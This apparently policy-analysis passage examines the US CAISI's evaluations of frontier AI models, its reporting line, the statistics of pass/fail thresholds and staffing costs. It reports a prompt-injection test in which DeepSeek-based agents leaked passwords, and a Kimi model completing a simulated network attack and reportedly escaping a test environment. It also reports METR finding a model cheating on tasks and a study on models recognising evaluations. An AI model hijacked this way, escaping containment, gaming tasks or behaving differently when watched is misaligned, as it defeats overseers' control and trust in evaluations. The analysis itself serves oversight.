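In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had also told CAISI to stop releasing its findings on frontier models. In a letter of June 26, Republican Senator Ted Budd argued that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and he asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). In August, Democratic Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing tests of whether Chinese models repeat propaganda.

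CAISI and the British institute released a joint report on a Chinese model in July, so the halt was not complete. But outsiders can read only a few of the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had finished by May. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute discovered and none that CAISI discovered. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but an agency that relied on CAISI's confirmation would still have little public evidence of how thorough the reviews are.

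CAISI's findings don't always influence the government's own decisions. According to Transformer, the center appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export control order, and Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. But the decision seems to have depended much more on senior officials and business leaders the president listened to.

In the November story, two unnamed former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office that AP didn't identify. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

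Both effects are possible, and their importance depends on the type of condition. Under an access condition, the White House could suppress a finding, but it could not use the test result to block a sale. Under a pass condition, officials who wanted to punish a developer, as they did Anthropic, could press CAISI to fail that developer's model. An informal reporting line makes such pressure harder to detect because the pressure may leave no record. A statute that set the center's duties and reporting line would help more than money alone.

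### What two published evaluations found

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on nine benchmarks, or standardized tests, covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). For cybersecurity, it used 285 difficult hacking puzzles. DeepSeek solved an estimated 32% of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%. The two models were nearly equal in mathematics.

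CAISI combined these results with a method from educational testing. The method assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, based on which models solved which tasks:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

In CAISI's method, a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models.

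DeepSeek's own results made the gap look like about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its benchmarks before it saw any scores, and two of them used tasks that were not public. But CAISI estimated the hacking score from only a sample of the puzzles. It also noted that its scores on one programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different instructions, supporting software and computing budgets.

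The report measured ability and cost, so it would not show whether the model was safe for Veterans Affairs to use on patients' letters. CAISI can test that as well. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, testers tried to hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions in the material the agents worked on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models, and some sent out users' passwords in the simulation. A letter summarizer faces a similar danger, because anyone can mail Veterans Affairs a letter containing hidden instructions.

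The joint report from July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It came out a week after the model's release and shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so reviewers can evidently work fast when they have to. The report describes two main tests.

In the first test, Kimi had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the second test, it had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

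The testers said this might overstate the danger because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers had left open on purpose. They also ran only a few tests because of how the model was hosted, and they measured how well Kimi attacks when told to, not what it might do unasked. In August, according to Khanna, the model escaped from an outside researcher's test environment and reached the open internet.

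### Why a pass condition needs better tests

Even an imperfect test is useful under an access condition, because CAISI can tell the developer that Kimi finished one attack in ten, explain the doubts, and let people judge. Under a pass condition, the same result would determine whether a sale goes ahead, and several features of today's tests make that hard to defend.

A model that should fail a test can pass it by chance. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attacks, and the standard requires that it never succeed. In ten attempts, it would have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing every time and so passing the test. CAISI would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

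The score also depends on how testers count cheating. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, measures a model's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes cheated, getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours under a third method. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

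If the government had set a limit of 50 hours, the developer could have pointed to the first number and CAISI to the other two. Counting cheating as failure gives a lower score to a model that gets around its instructions, even though that behavior is a reason to worry about the model. Reviewers would have to settle such questions before the test, because a company that loses a contract will challenge whichever answer hurt it.

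Models can often recognize a test, too. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well be better at this. The study does not show that models hide abilities when they notice a test, but a model that did could pass the review and then behave differently for customers.

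Testers can look for this by reading a model's written reasoning, and IFP notes that a single evaluation can produce hundreds of pages of it. They also need to read the steps an agent takes. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that older methods check only the final result. An agent might book the right flight and still do something harmful on the way.

In chemistry, it can be hard even to define a pass. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. The questions are ambiguous because the same process could make a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 models, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that they usually answered even when they recognized the potential for misuse. A rule against answering such questions would also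 fail models for helping ordinary chemists.

A narrow pass mark may still work. An agency could reasonably refuse a model for summarizing letters if it obeyed hidden instructions in more than a set share of trials, because the test closely resembles the job and the agency can decide how much risk it accepts. It is much harder to set a mark for whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

### Updates and a rough estimate of the workload

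Each material change to a model, or to the software around it, could require another review, and the tests also need updating. IFP expects CAISI could use most tests for years after building them. That seems optimistic for cybersecurity, since the best models already finish the 32-step attack in six or seven out of ten attempts, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

The following estimate rests on assumed numbers, because CAISI has not published how long its reviews take:

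- Six developers, the five with agreements and Meta, each release four major models a year, which makes 24 models.
- Each model has three updates a year that change its abilities or safeguards, which makes 72 updates.
- A full review takes 20 staff-weeks, such as five people working for four weeks. An update takes five staff-weeks.
- Each reviewer works 44 weeks a year, and half of CAISI's staff do reviews. The rest build tests, study foreign models, write guidelines or run the office.
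- A pass condition doubles the work, because CAISI must repeat tests, document its decisions and answer appeals.

The budgets use IFP's costs, which come to about $454,000 per post.

| What CAISI would have to do | Staff-weeks a year | Reviewers | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access condition, major models only** | 480 | 11 | $10 million |
| **Access condition, with updates** | 840 | 19 | $17 million |
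| **Pass condition, with updates** | 1,680 | 38 | $35 million |

CAISI's record gives some support to the first row. If it did its 40 evaluations between August 2024, when it announced its first agreements, and May 2026, it averaged about 23 a year. But some of the evaluations covered Chinese models, and some were probably much smaller than a full review. If a full review and an update each took twice as long as assumed here, every number in the table would double, and the current budget would not cover even the major models.

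The timing of submissions matters as much as the yearly total, because developers tend to release models in response to one another. If four developers submitted new models in the same month, CAISI would have 80 staff-weeks of work. Its 11 reviewers would need more than seven weeks to finish, so they could not meet a 30-day deadline without help.

Updates are the easiest place to save time. CAISI could rerun its automated tests on each update and do a longer review only if the results changed. If each update took one staff-week on average, the access condition with updates would need about 13 reviewers and $11 million. The reruns would miss new kinds of behavior that the tests don't measure, but that weakness is tolerable when the result does not decide whether a sale goes ahead.

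### Who else could review

The National Security Agency (NSA) already has a formal role under Executive Order 14409. It knows far more about hacking than most agencies and can use classified information. But its role is limited to cyber capabilities, and a company that lost a contract over a secret threshold would struggle to contest the result. The NSA is also part of the Pentagon, which buys AI models and has been in litigation with Anthropic. Budd's suggestion that the NSA and CAISI work together is more practical. The NSA could supply the classified cyber tests, while CAISI dealt with developers and covered biology and chemistry.

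**Federally funded research centers** are organizations outside the government that do research for it under long-term agreements. In her article for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu proposed that the Pentagon choose some of them to assess models under the order. She named centers at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. These centers have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on fees from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

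This is probably the best way to add capacity quickly, though Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. The centers would be independent of developers but not of the Pentagon, which sponsors them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests a new center sponsored by the Commerce Department instead. That would avoid the Pentagon's conflict of interest but take longer to set up.

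**Private companies** could carry out reviews or build tests for CAISI. AP points out that the largest developers can limit the access of the evaluators they hire or stop using them. Building tests raises fewer problems. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the company could repeat its chemistry work in any subject the government chose, but Scale published the first benchmark 20 months after announcing the partnership in February 2025. Meta, itself an AI developer, bought nearly half of Scale in 2025. CAISI would need to keep such a company from sharing the test questions with its investors or customers.

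The Commerce Department's **National AI Center** has a similar name to CAISI but is a separate office. CAISI is part of NIST, while the National AI Center is part of the International Trade Administration, which helps American companies export. The center opened in San Francisco in March 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* that in July the department's chief technology officer, Moksh Jawa, said the center could also serve as an "evaluative front end" for AI companies that want to sell to federal agencies, and that he hoped to develop this role with GSA.

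Smith's article describes no role for CAISI in that plan. The National AI Center's staff specialize in exports and in bringing AI products to market, so they could help a small company find the right agency or prepare its paperwork. They are poorly qualified to judge whether a model is dangerous, and because the center exists to promote American AI companies, it has a reason to want their products approved. The center could still help by sending companies to CAISI early enough for a review to finish before the agency needs the product.
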